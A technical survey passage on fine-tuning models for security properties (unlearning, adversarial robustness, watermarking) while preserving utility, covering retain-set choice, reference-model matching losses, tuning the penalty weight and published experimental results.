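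The original training data cover everything the model learned from, but most developers who fine-tune a published model cannot get them. Even the company that trained the model may not have kept all the data, because storage is expensive and the data may contain private information. Public text and photographs are a cheap substitute, and they worked well as general protection in the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues. However, they may contain little about a specialised subject that the model's users care about.

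A reference language model can generate the clean text. This needs no outside data and shows how the model responds to a given set of prompts. However, answers that the model rarely gives will rarely appear in the text, and English prompts will produce mostly English. Clean data can also come from ordinary inputs similar to those the security property is meant to affect. For example, a developer adding a safeguard might include harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill an unresponsive computer program, because the model could easily learn to refuse them by mistake.

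### Evidence from machine unlearning

The best evidence on clean data comes from *machine unlearning*, which trains a model to lose specified knowledge, such as private facts or instructions for making weapons, while keeping everything else. Most methods combine one loss on the material to forget with another on a *retain set*, which serves as the clean data. The second loss can train the model to give correct answers or to match the outputs of a frozen copy of the original model.

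*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of retained data that lie close to the material to forget. Direct neighbours are closely connected to the target person or event. Indirect neighbours share something more general, such as a profession. For the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi, they include another historian, Leonardo Bruni. Syntactic neighbours are questions with the same grammatical form but an unrelated subject.

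The grammatical form of the clean data matters a great deal. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) made models forget particular people or other named entities and found that performance dropped most on syntactic neighbours, questions similar in grammatical form to the ones being forgotten. Using these neighbours as the retain set protected performance on them, and protected other kinds of questions at least as well as other retain sets did.

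Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, ran a more controlled test. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. On a set of retained questions, they trained it to match the frozen original's probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Most of these questions covered topics that varied in how closely they related to the disaster. Some copied the form of a question to forget. For example, one asked how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres, which resembles a question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Others used a word from the topic in an unrelated sense, such as a question about the depth of the ocean's Challenger Deep. The rest tested general knowledge.

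Peleg and colleagues then left out one part at a time and adjusted the length of training so that every model saw the same number of examples. The table gives accuracy on new questions, in percent.

| Retain set | All retained questions | Same form | Same words | Related topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 51.1 | 36 | 70 | 33.2 | 86 |
| Full retain set | 50.5 | 32 | 62 | 34.4 | 88 |
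| Without same-form questions | 48.5 | 30 | 64 | 30.8 | 86 |
| Without same-word questions | 49.5 | 31 | 68 | 32.4 | 85 |
| Without general knowledge | 50.0 | 33 | 66 | 32.8 | 86 |

Every unlearned model forgot all 25 facts. Leaving out the same-form questions caused the largest loss, two points overall, much of it on related topics. One explanation is that the model can learn to refuse by recognising a question's form instead of its subject, and same-form questions with normal answers make this shortcut fail. A separate test by Peleg and colleagues fits this explanation. They normally paired each question to forget with a retained question in the same format, and when they dropped this pairing, overall accuracy fell to 48.0%.

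These effects are small, though, and some of the variation is probably noise. Accuracy on same-word questions even rose from 62% to 68% when those questions were left out of training. Peleg and colleagues suggest that leaving them out made little difference because some of the related topics contain the same words.

They saw much larger changes when they replaced a narrow retain set of only closely related topics with the full one. With GradDiff, an unlearning method that trains on the correct answers to retained questions, accuracy on retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%. With their own matching method, it rose from 47.1% to 50.5%. They also changed the questions to forget and retuned the methods, so the retain set does not explain the whole difference. Still, matching lost less accuracy than GradDiff with the narrow set, which is consistent with the earlier argument for matching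 probabilities instead of training on labels.

Similarity of form can also weaken the property. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that training an unlearned model on harmless text can bring back what it forgot, and that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. Same-form questions did not stop the model from forgetting in the Challenger test, where both losses were applied at once, but later fine-tuning on such questions could be riskier. In the same paper, rephrasing the material to forget in many different ways before unlearning made the forgetting more durable and reduced the conflict with utility. Developers adding other properties could vary their attack or refusal examples in the same way.

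The evidence for text generated by the model itself is weaker. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built retain sets by repeatedly asking a model about the person to forget, collecting the names that kept coming up and having the model write questions about them. To forget Taylor Swift, the retain set might include a question about Ed Sheeran. The original model scored 0.690 on knowledge related to the target. After unlearning with a KL penalty, it scored 0.616 when the penalty used the model's own questions and 0.603 when it used Wikipedia text. Training on the answers instead of using the KL penalty gave 0.584 with the model's questions and 0.564 with Wikipedia. The model's own questions therefore helped slightly more than Wikipedia, but plain unlearning without any retain set scored 0.638 and forgot slightly more, so the retain set may not have helped at all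 in this setting.

Adding more data of the same kind does not necessarily help either. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cut its retained Wikipedia text from 500 examples to 25, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not decline steadily. A developer with limited time should probably spend it finding different kinds of input. For image classifiers, *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes an automatic way to find inputs close to the target. It ranks ordinary images by the similarity of their internal features and treats the top 10% as close.

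*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on an online forum, argues against relying on retained data at all. Training on a retain set repairs damage after it has happened, but this takes a lot of compute and misses some of the damage, so the report recommends restricting the weight updates to prevent it. The same criticism applies to reference matching, but a developer can combine the two approaches by restricting the updates and using the matching loss to correct any remaining drift.

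### The cost of the reference outputs

Collecting suitable clean data can take longer than using them. *CURaTE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that needs no retain set. It counts 6,594 retained examples across four common benchmarks and argues that gathering such data is too slow for urgent removal requests.

Running the reference model adds about a third to the computation for each clean batch. A training update takes about three times as much computation as simply running a model, because it also works backwards through the network to find the gradients. The reference needs only the simple run. In robustness training, the reference accounts for an even smaller share of the total, because finding adversarial examples takes many runs of the modified model.

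The extra memory is also moderate. A reference model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training a model of that size often takes about 128 gigabytes, because the program also stores gradients and running averages for every weight. Developers who freeze the model and train only a small add-on don't need a second copy, since they can switch off the add-on to get the reference model.

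A language model's output scores can take up a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the scores for a batch of 32,768 tokens take about 10 gigabytes per model. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) reduces this memory use by processing the text in chunks. For each chunk, the program computes the modified model's scores, adds the necessary values to running totals and discards the scores. It then recomputes the scores when calculating the gradients.

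*Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out that training needs only one model in memory if the developer records the reference model's outputs in advance. But the recorded outputs cover only inputs fixed beforehand, so training cannot use text that the modified model has just written or new random crops of photographs. Saving outputs for only some positions in each text reduces storage, but training then cannot switch to other positions that turn out to need more correction.

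*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) compares the storage needed per token. The last column scales these figures up to 10 million tokens.

| Saved output | Bytes per token | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 303,872 | 3.0 terabytes |
| Final hidden state | 8,192 | 82 gigabytes |
| The 256 most probable tokens | 1,536 | 15 gigabytes |

Keeping only the most probable tokens saves the most space but can make the matching loss damage the model. Suppose the reference gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the developer keeps only the top two and rescales them to add up to one. The targets become 0.78, 0.22 and 0. For a modified model that still matches the reference exactly, the gradient is about (−0.08, −0.02, +0.10) instead of zero, so training pushes the model away from the reference. Comparing the two models only on the kept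 tokens removes this push, but then the modified model can move any amount of probability to the other tokens without penalty.

*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) solves this by saving tokens drawn at random according to the reference's probabilities, which makes the gradient correct on average but noisier. Saving the final hidden state avoids both problems. This is the last list of numbers the network computes before the scores, and multiplying it by the reference's output matrix reproduces all the scores exactly. It takes 37 times less space than the full scores, so it looks like the best compromise for a fixed set of clean text. Image embeddings are small enough to save whole, since a million of them, at 768 two-byte numbers each, take about 1.5 gigabytes.

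### Signs of a bad choice

Poorly chosen clean data can seriously damage a model while barely changing its overall scores. When Peleg and colleagues used GradDiff with the narrow retain set, the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.0% to 56.8%, but its accuracy on questions about the Challenger shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster fell from 44% to zero. With the same retain set, most methods also made the model fail a question about the letters in the word "Challenger". One of them, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to the material to forget, made the model react to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger".

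Damage may also appear only when an ordinary question follows something close to the target. Ling and colleagues tested a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU. It scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% (guessing would give 25%) when a question about hazardous knowledge came before each MMLU question. Their own method scored 43.0% on the same test, so at least 13.6 points of RMU's loss came from the unlearning method, not the distraction. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced nonsense when an introduction mentioning biosecurity came before the same question.

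Test data that resemble the clean data too closely can hide such problems. Kang and colleagues trained and tested their autoencoder on paintings, and after the first stage it reconstructed the test paintings slightly better than the original did (27.7 decibels versus 27.2). They attribute this to the use of paintings in both sets and warn that it does not show that the protection has no downside. Photographs or diagrams might have given a different result.

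Averages hide losses in the same way. If 5% of a test is in Spanish, a 20-point drop in Spanish lowers the overall score by just one point. Developers should report results separately for each language, subject and type of task, and measure the KL divergence from the reference for each on inputs that were not in the clean data. If the divergence is high in Spanish but low on new English text, the clean data probably need more Spanish. If it is high even on the clean data, adding more kinds of input will not solve the problem, because the model does not match the reference even on the inputs used to train it. If the divergence is low but the Spanish answers are poor, the reference model was probably poor at Spanish too.

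## Setting the weight between utility and security

After choosing the reference model and the clean data, the developer has to decide how strongly to enforce the match. A λ copied from someone else's work is a poor guide, partly because its effect depends on whether the program sums or averages the matching loss over tokens. For a 500-token answer, summing the KL divergence gives a loss 500 times larger than averaging it, so the same λ has 500 times the effect.

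Even similar set-ups can need different values of the weight λ. Riemer and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with a weight of 0.01. Chavan and colleagues tried 0.01, a smaller weight and a larger one on another Qwen model, but none was reliable, and the effect differed between financial and science questions. Developers therefore have to find λ by experiment on their own model and data.

### Training at several values

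Developers usually run a *sweep*. They train several copies of the model from the same starting weights, with values of λ spaced by factors of about ten, and measure the utility and security of each copy on inputs kept out of training. Plotting utility against security gives an approximate trade-off frontier. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) draws such a curve by varying the strength of a penalty, then compares it with the curves of other methods. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing one setting of each method, since any method can preserve utility by barely changing the model.

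The sweep by Riemer and colleagues shows how to read the results. Their models learned writing tasks instead of a security property, but the procedure is the same. Some runs also used *replay*, which mixes next-token training on general web text into the fine-tuning. The table gives averages, in points, over four model sizes. A negative loss means scores on the general benchmarks improved.

| λ | Replay | Loss on general benchmarks | Gain on the new tasks | Decision |
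|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 15.4 | 2.5 | discard |
| 0.001 | no | 8.4 | 2.7 | keep |
| 0.01 | no | 1.2 | 1.8 | keep |
| 0.1 | no | 0.0 | 0.7 | discard |
| 0 | yes | 5.4 | 2.4 | discard |
| 0.001 | yes | 2.8 | 2.6 | keep |
| 0.01 | yes | −0.1 | 1.5 | keep |
| 0.1 | yes | −0.2 | 0.4 | keep |

A run is *dominated* if another run is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Dominated runs can be discarded. Plain fine-tuning, in the top row, is worse than λ = 0.001 on both measures. None of the other five runs is dominated, so the choice among them depends on how much utility the developer is willing to give up. If the limit is two points, the best choice is λ = 0.01 without replay, which gains 1.8 points on the new tasks. Raising the limit to three points would allow λ = 0.001 with replay, which gains 2.6.

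The developer should fix this budget before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons for accepting a larger loss. Differences as small as that between −0.1 and −0.2 may be noise, so the leading candidates need repeat runs with different random seeds. The best candidate in a sweep also tends to look better than it is, partly because of luck, so the final measurement should use test data that played no part in the choice.

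### An example with two directions

To see what the matching loss contributes at each value of λ, suppose the weights can change in only two directions, by amounts a and b. The security property requires a + b = 1, and the change reduces utility by 9a² + b². The terms are squared because, in the earlier approximation, the KL divergence grows with the square of a small weight change. Both directions contribute equally to the security property, but a change in the first reduces utility nine times as much as a change of the same size in the second.

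Splitting the change equally, with a = b = 0.5, does 2.5 units of damage. The least damaging split is a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which does 0.9. This split still includes a little of a, the more damaging direction, because the first small step in any direction does almost no damage. The total can reach zero only if some direction does no damage. If b were such a direction, training could set b = 1 and a = 0.

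During training, a property loss of (1 − a − b)² replaces the strict requirement. Minimising this loss plus λ times the utility cost gives the following results.

| λ | a | b | Property loss | Utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.826 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.474 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.81 | 0.009 |

In every row b is nine times a, because the matching loss penalises movement in b's direction less. λ only sets how far the model moves. When λ is exactly zero, every split that adds up to 1 is equally good, and gradient descent from the original weights ends at the equal split because the property loss pushes the model equally hard in both directions. A tiny positive λ, given enough training, moves the model to the split with the lowest matching loss, reducing that loss from 2.5 to about 0.9 with almost no loss of security. This may help explain why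 λ = 0.001 beat plain fine-tuning on both measures in the sweep above.

Real models have billions of directions, and *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much the useful ones overlap with the damaging ones. Its method selects fine-tuning examples that improve a target skill while keeping the predicted KL divergence on a set of reference prompts within a limit. In a simulation, one direction caused 25 times as much drift as another. When the target skill lay mostly along the high-drift direction, this was the only method that controlled the drift, and it gave up some improvement in the skill to do so. When the skill lay along the low-drift direction, the limit made no difference.

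They found both situations in a language model with 7 billion weights. For medical exam questions, 77% of the candidate examples helped partly through directions that also affected the reference answers. Training on randomly chosen examples raised the medical score by 3.3 points and lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 6.9. Their selection method reduced the gain to 1.5 points and the loss to 3.8. For emotional-support conversations, only 8% of the candidate examples did this, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge rose with every selection method. A developer therefore needs to measure whether there is a conflict.

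### Setting a budget for drift

Instead of choosing λ, the developer can choose the amount of drift to allow and let the training program adjust λ. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{property}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{clean}}}\big[d(p_{\theta_0}(x), p_\theta(x))\big] \le B,$$

where B is the budget. After each update of the weights, or every few updates, the program also changes λ:

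$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{average drift} - B)\big).$$

The number η sets how fast λ changes. While the average drift exceeds the budget, λ rises and pulls the model back toward the reference. Otherwise λ falls, and the property loss can move the model further from the reference. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) applies this kind of rule in reinforcement learning. The drift on a single batch is noisy, so *ARES* (2025), a training method for models that reason about images and text, adjusts its weight using a moving average of the KL divergence.

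Suppose the two-direction example has a budget of 0.5 and starts at λ = 1 with η = 1, and the model trains to completion before each change of λ. The utility cost is initially 0.25, which is below the budget, so λ falls to 0.75. It then falls to 0.57, 0.46 and 0.41 before settling at 0.38, where the utility cost equals the budget and the property loss is 0.065.

With a budget of 3, however, λ would fall to zero. Training could then end at the equal split, where drift is 2.5, although a drift of 0.9 would have been enough. The rule keeps drift within the budget but does not minimize it. Keeping λ above a small minimum avoids this unnecessary drift.

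The budget can be based on the drift measured in sweep runs whose loss of utility was acceptable. Jung and colleagues also give a bound that makes the budget easier to interpret. If the average KL divergence from the original model is D, the probability of any chosen kind of bad output rises by at most √(D/2) on average over the prompts. A budget of 0.005 nats per answer therefore limits this rise to five percentage points. For a language model, D covers the whole answer, so the limit per token has to be far stricter.

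*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) minimises the loss on attacked images while requiring a minimum level of performance on unaltered ones. This constrains utility directly instead of using drift from the reference model as a stand-in, but an accuracy requirement needs labelled data and protects only the tasks that the labels cover.

### Early stopping and averaging

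A developer can also limit drift without a matching loss. *Early stopping* ends training before the model has moved too far. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) treats the number of training steps and the learning rate (the size of each step) as controls on the trade-off between learning and forgetting, since more and larger steps teach the new task better but cause more forgetting. *Weight averaging* moves the model part of the way back after training, to θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀), with α between 0 and 1.

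For small changes, averaging reduces drift faster than it reduces the new behaviour. *LoGRA* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning method, uses the fact that multiplying an update by α multiplies its predicted KL divergence by α². Halving an update is therefore enough to bring it within the limit if its predicted divergence is four times what is permitted. At α = 0.8, the model keeps 80% of the weight change but only 64% of the predicted drift.

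Early stopping and averaging don't favor the direction that does less damage to utility. In the two-direction example, plain fine-tuning moves a and b equally, so stopping halfway gives a = b = 0.25, as does averaging the finished model equally with the original. The property loss there is 0.25 and the utility loss is 0.625. Matching with λ = 1.11 reaches the same property loss at a = 0.05 and b = 0.45, where the utility loss is 0.225. At every level of security in this example, early stopping and averaging lose about 2.8 times as much utility as matching. Training a real network rarely follows a straight line, so the difference could be larger or smaller.

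Selecting a checkpoint or averaging models takes less computation than sweeping λ. One training run supplies dozens of checkpoints and any number of averages, which only need testing, whereas a sweep over five values needs five runs. Both methods are good baselines, because a matching loss that does no better than averaging is not worth its extra computation. Averaging can also adjust the balance between utility and security in a model trained with matching. Riemer and colleagues suggest merging the fine-tuned and original models as a complement to their penalty, though they did not test it.

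### Is the loss unavoidable for robustness?

Better tuning cannot help if every robust model has to be less accurate on clean inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem and proved that robust models must lose accuracy on it. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, because they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at a small number η for positive examples and −η for negative ones.

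Averaging the faint features cancels most of their noise. With 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time, so a model that uses it is more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the faint features of a positive example look like those of a negative one. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

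The attack makes the 95% of examples with a correct strong feature look exactly like the other 5%, for which the right answer is the opposite one. Suppose a model has 99% clean accuracy. Even if all its mistakes fall within that 5%, it gets at least four fifths of the group right. It must then get at least four fifths of the attacked examples that look the same wrong, which leaves a robust accuracy of at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a model with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

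$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A model that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points, and more training data cannot recover those points. A matching loss would hinder robustness in this problem, because an accurate reference model relies on the faint features and matching it preserves that reliance.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

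$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach, ε, of a point where its answer changes. The robust error is the sum of the two. Accuracy and robustness conflict, for example, on a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has no natural error there, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each.

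TRADES is a training method that adds a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on an input and on an attacked copy of it. The model being trained supplies both outputs, so there is no frozen model. TRADES also has a setting called λ, but it divides a term inside the robustness penalty. In the strip example, a very large λ leads to the perfect classifier, and a very small λ leads to one that always answers "positive".

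Real photographs may not resemble either example. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections, using the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments typically change each value by at most 0.031. The gap between classes was at least three times the usual size of an attack in all four collections, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images.

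If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest image is perfectly accurate. It is also robust to any change smaller than r, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They point out that the bell curves in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues overlap, and that the bound there applies only to attacks of at least 2η, which is enough to move a typical example of one class to the centre of the other.

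Their argument shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The nearest-image classifier requires every possible image of each class, and the networks that Yang and colleagues trained for robustness still had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to current training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a reason why better methods might not be enough. It constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning method always reaches 100% clean accuracy, yet every learning method averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family. One fragile feature always reveals the label, but the robust rule varies between problems, and the training examples don't determine which rule applies.

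Results from 2026 support both sides. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They proved that the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times ε of the most accurate boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. The two boundaries converge as attacks get smaller. The strips don't contradict this, because they narrow as the attack shrinks, while the theorem keeps the data fixed. But the finite-data version of the theorem needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, which is impractical for photographs.

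*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case. The proof assumes that the classes are overlapping bell curves, so they lack the separation that Yang and colleagues rely on. The dispute is therefore mostly about which assumptions fit real data. For photographs, lost accuracy seems more likely to come from the difficulty of learning a robust rule than from overlapping classes.

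Matching the reference model can add another conflict between utility and security. Suppose two clean inputs are less than 2ε apart and the reference model labels one "cat" and the other "dog". The point halfway between them is less than ε from each. A model whose label is constant within ε of each input must give both inputs the halfway point's label, so it cannot match the reference on both, whatever network is used and however long it is trained.

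This conflict can occur even when classes are well separated, because it depends on the reference's labels, which may be wrong. Two nearly identical frames from a video of a dog could produce it if the reference labels one of them a cat. Such pairs are probably rare in curated collections and more common in large sets of unlabelled images. The developer can leave them out of the matching loss. An attacker can fool the reference near almost every clean image, but that does not matter here because the matching loss compares the two models only on the clean images themselves.

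### The minimum change for a watermark

For a watermark with a fixed key, write F for the distribution of text from the original model and G for the distribution of marked text. The detector flags some set S of possible texts. Its detection rate is G(S) and its false alarm rate on the original model's text is F(S). The definition of total variation distance and Pinsker's inequality then give

$$G(S) - F(S) \le \mathrm{TV}(F,G) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,F)}.$$

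This limit applies to every detector. Suppose the watermark changes the model by 0.005 nats per token. Over 20 tokens the total is 0.1 nats, so the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most about 0.22. Over 200 tokens the total is 1 nat and the limit rises to about 0.71. Beyond 400 tokens the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the detector.

He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, derived the exact minimum. For a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, with α + β at most 1,

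$$\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,F) \ge (1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + \beta\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Catching 95% of marked texts with 1% false alarms takes at least 4.18 nats, or about 835 tokens at 0.005 nats each.

An ordinary watermark needs more text than this. *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses the common design that makes a secret set of tokens slightly more likely. If the set normally has half the probability, a change of 0.005 nats per token raises its share to about 55%. The last column below gives the detection rate from the paper's formula, treating the tokens as independent. All the figures assume 5% false alarms.

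| Length in tokens | Total KL (nats) | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate of the ordinary watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 17% | 11% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 56% | 41% |
| 800 | 4.0 | 100% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues use the formula to choose a watermark's settings without a sweep. The developer fixes a KL budget and, for each possible size of the secret set, calculates the strength that uses the whole budget. The developer then picks the size with the highest predicted detection rate. In their tests on four language models, settings chosen this way gave a better trade-off than those chosen by several existing methods.

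The theory of He, Xu and colleagues gives a value for λ. They train the model with a reward for text that the detector flags and a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. For 1% false alarms and 95% detection, the correct reward is 7.54 with a penalty weight of 1, which is equivalent to a reward of 1 with λ = 0.13. The calculation assumes that training finds the best possible distribution over whole texts. They tested it on a table of survey responses, where finding that distribution is easy, and not on a language model.

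Some watermarks nevertheless leave text undistorted *on average over keys*. Suppose the original model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the owner chooses one of two keys by tossing a coin. The marked model always outputs "yes" under one key and "no" under the other. For someone who doesn't know the key, each answer still has a probability of one half. The owner flags any answer that matches the key, which includes every marked answer and half of the unmarked ones, so the detection rate exceeds the false alarm rate by 0.5.

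This is consistent with the bound, which applies to each key separately. With the key fixed, the marked model always gives the same answer, and its total variation distance from the original is also 0.5. The distortion disappears only in the average over the two keys.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, calculated how well such schemes can work when the detector knows the random numbers used to generate the text. If the original model gives text x a probability of Q(x), the lowest possible miss rate with no average distortion is

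$$\sum_x \max\big(Q(x) - \alpha,\ 0\big).$$

A detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch every marked text when there are 100 equally likely texts, but it must miss half the marked texts when there are only 50. The average distortion can be zero, but the text has to be unpredictable enough to hide the mark.

He, Xu and colleagues object that a deployed system computes its "random" numbers from a fixed key, so they are not random, and that the theory leaves out the resulting distortion. Users may not notice this distortion in a single answer, which can look as natural as before if the system combines the key with the preceding words to produce new numbers for each passage. The distortion is easier to see when the same prompt is repeated, because the answers vary less than the original model's.

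A watermark can keep some of this variety by leaving the choice of each token partly random after the key is fixed. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) proves that one such scheme, textGrain, is harder to detect than the Gumbel-max watermark, in which the key determines every token. But it finds that keeping this randomness does not necessarily make a watermark harder to detect.

A model with the watermark in its weights has only one key, so training depends on the distortion under that key. The matching loss compares the marked model with the original on each input. It therefore penalises the whole difference between them, including any part that would average out over other keys and that no user could notice.

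## Making image models resist adversarial inputs

Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups fine-tuned CLIP to withstand adversarially altered images. They all trained on such images, but they differed in which images they gave the frozen original and which of its outputs they trained the modified model to match.

### An attack inside every training step

Adversarial fine-tuning puts one optimisation inside another:

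$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a training image, y is its label, and δ is a list of changes, one for each colour value of each pixel. No change may exceed ε, the *radius* of the attack. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 1/255 of that range lets the attacker move each value by at most one step. The inner part searches for the changes that raise the loss most, and the outer part updates the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image.

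Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate the solution with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes the repeated small steps described earlier and cuts back any change larger than ε. Each step runs the network forwards and backwards, so an update with a ten-step search takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary fine-tuning update.

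Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A typical CLIP input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose a score has a slope of either +s or −s with respect to each value. Random changes of 1/255 in either direction mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 1.5s. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all move the score the same way, the effects add up to about 590s.

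### TeCoA

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the starting point for most later methods, in 2023. They trained CLIP's image network to match attacked ImageNet photographs to the right phrase out of 1,000, one for each category. The text network stayed frozen, but TeCoA has no reference model, so only the property loss acts on the image network.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give two reasons why this damages the model. The loss measures similarity only to the ImageNet phrases, so an image's embedding can move far relative to any other phrase without penalty. It also uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, so training could double the length of one image's embedding and halve another's without affecting the loss. Sorting images into categories would still work, but many systems that combine CLIP with a language model use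 the raw embedding, including its length.

Published scores for TeCoA also depend on how well each group tuned it. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used a two-step search and ten passes through the data. Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results with a ten-step search, two passes and a different optimiser.

### PMG-AFT and the attacked reference

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, added a frozen copy of CLIP to TeCoA. Writing x′ for the attacked image, their loss is

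$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x', y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first term trains the modified model to classify the attacked image correctly. The second pulls the modified model's output probabilities towards those of the frozen model. The third pulls the modified model's outputs on the attacked image towards its own outputs on the clean one. This third term is much like the penalty in TRADES and doesn't involve the frozen model. Wang and colleagues got their best results with α and β both set to 1.

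In the second term, both models receive the *attacked* image. The frozen CLIP's output on that image is an odd target, because attacks easily fool the frozen model. The two models are identical when training begins, so an alteration that fools one also fools the other, and the frozen model can supply a wrong answer. Later, the search targets the modified model's weaknesses, which the frozen model may share only in part. No term compares the two models on clean images, so PMG-AFT protects clean accuracy only indirectly, through attacked images that look almost the same as clean ones.

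Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 categories, and tested it on that set and 15 others. They then added the terms one at a time.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.98 | 17.38 |
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| TeCoA and the reference term | 58.28 | 28.44 |
| All three terms | 55.72 | 32.04 |

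The reference term recovered 11.3 of the 13.0 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost, and it slightly improved robustness. Adding the consistency term then raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Most of PMG-AFT's extra robustness therefore came from the consistency term, which needs no reference model.

Later tests did not reproduce the large gain in clean accuracy. In the comparisons described earlier, Xing and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points, and Zhang and colleagues found a loss. The attack used for the table also seems to have been weak, since the original CLIP classified 17.38% of the attacked images correctly. In the test by Xing and colleagues, a ten-step search with the same radius reduced CLIP's accuracy to 3.06%. When Wang and colleagues switched to AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, PMG-AFT's robust accuracy fell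 to 17.91% and TeCoA's to 10.33%. PMG-AFT was still ahead, but the absolute figures in the table are too high.

They also tried other ways to measure the difference from the frozen model, at the output or one layer before it:

| What the reference term compares | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, KL divergence | 55.71 | 31.95 |
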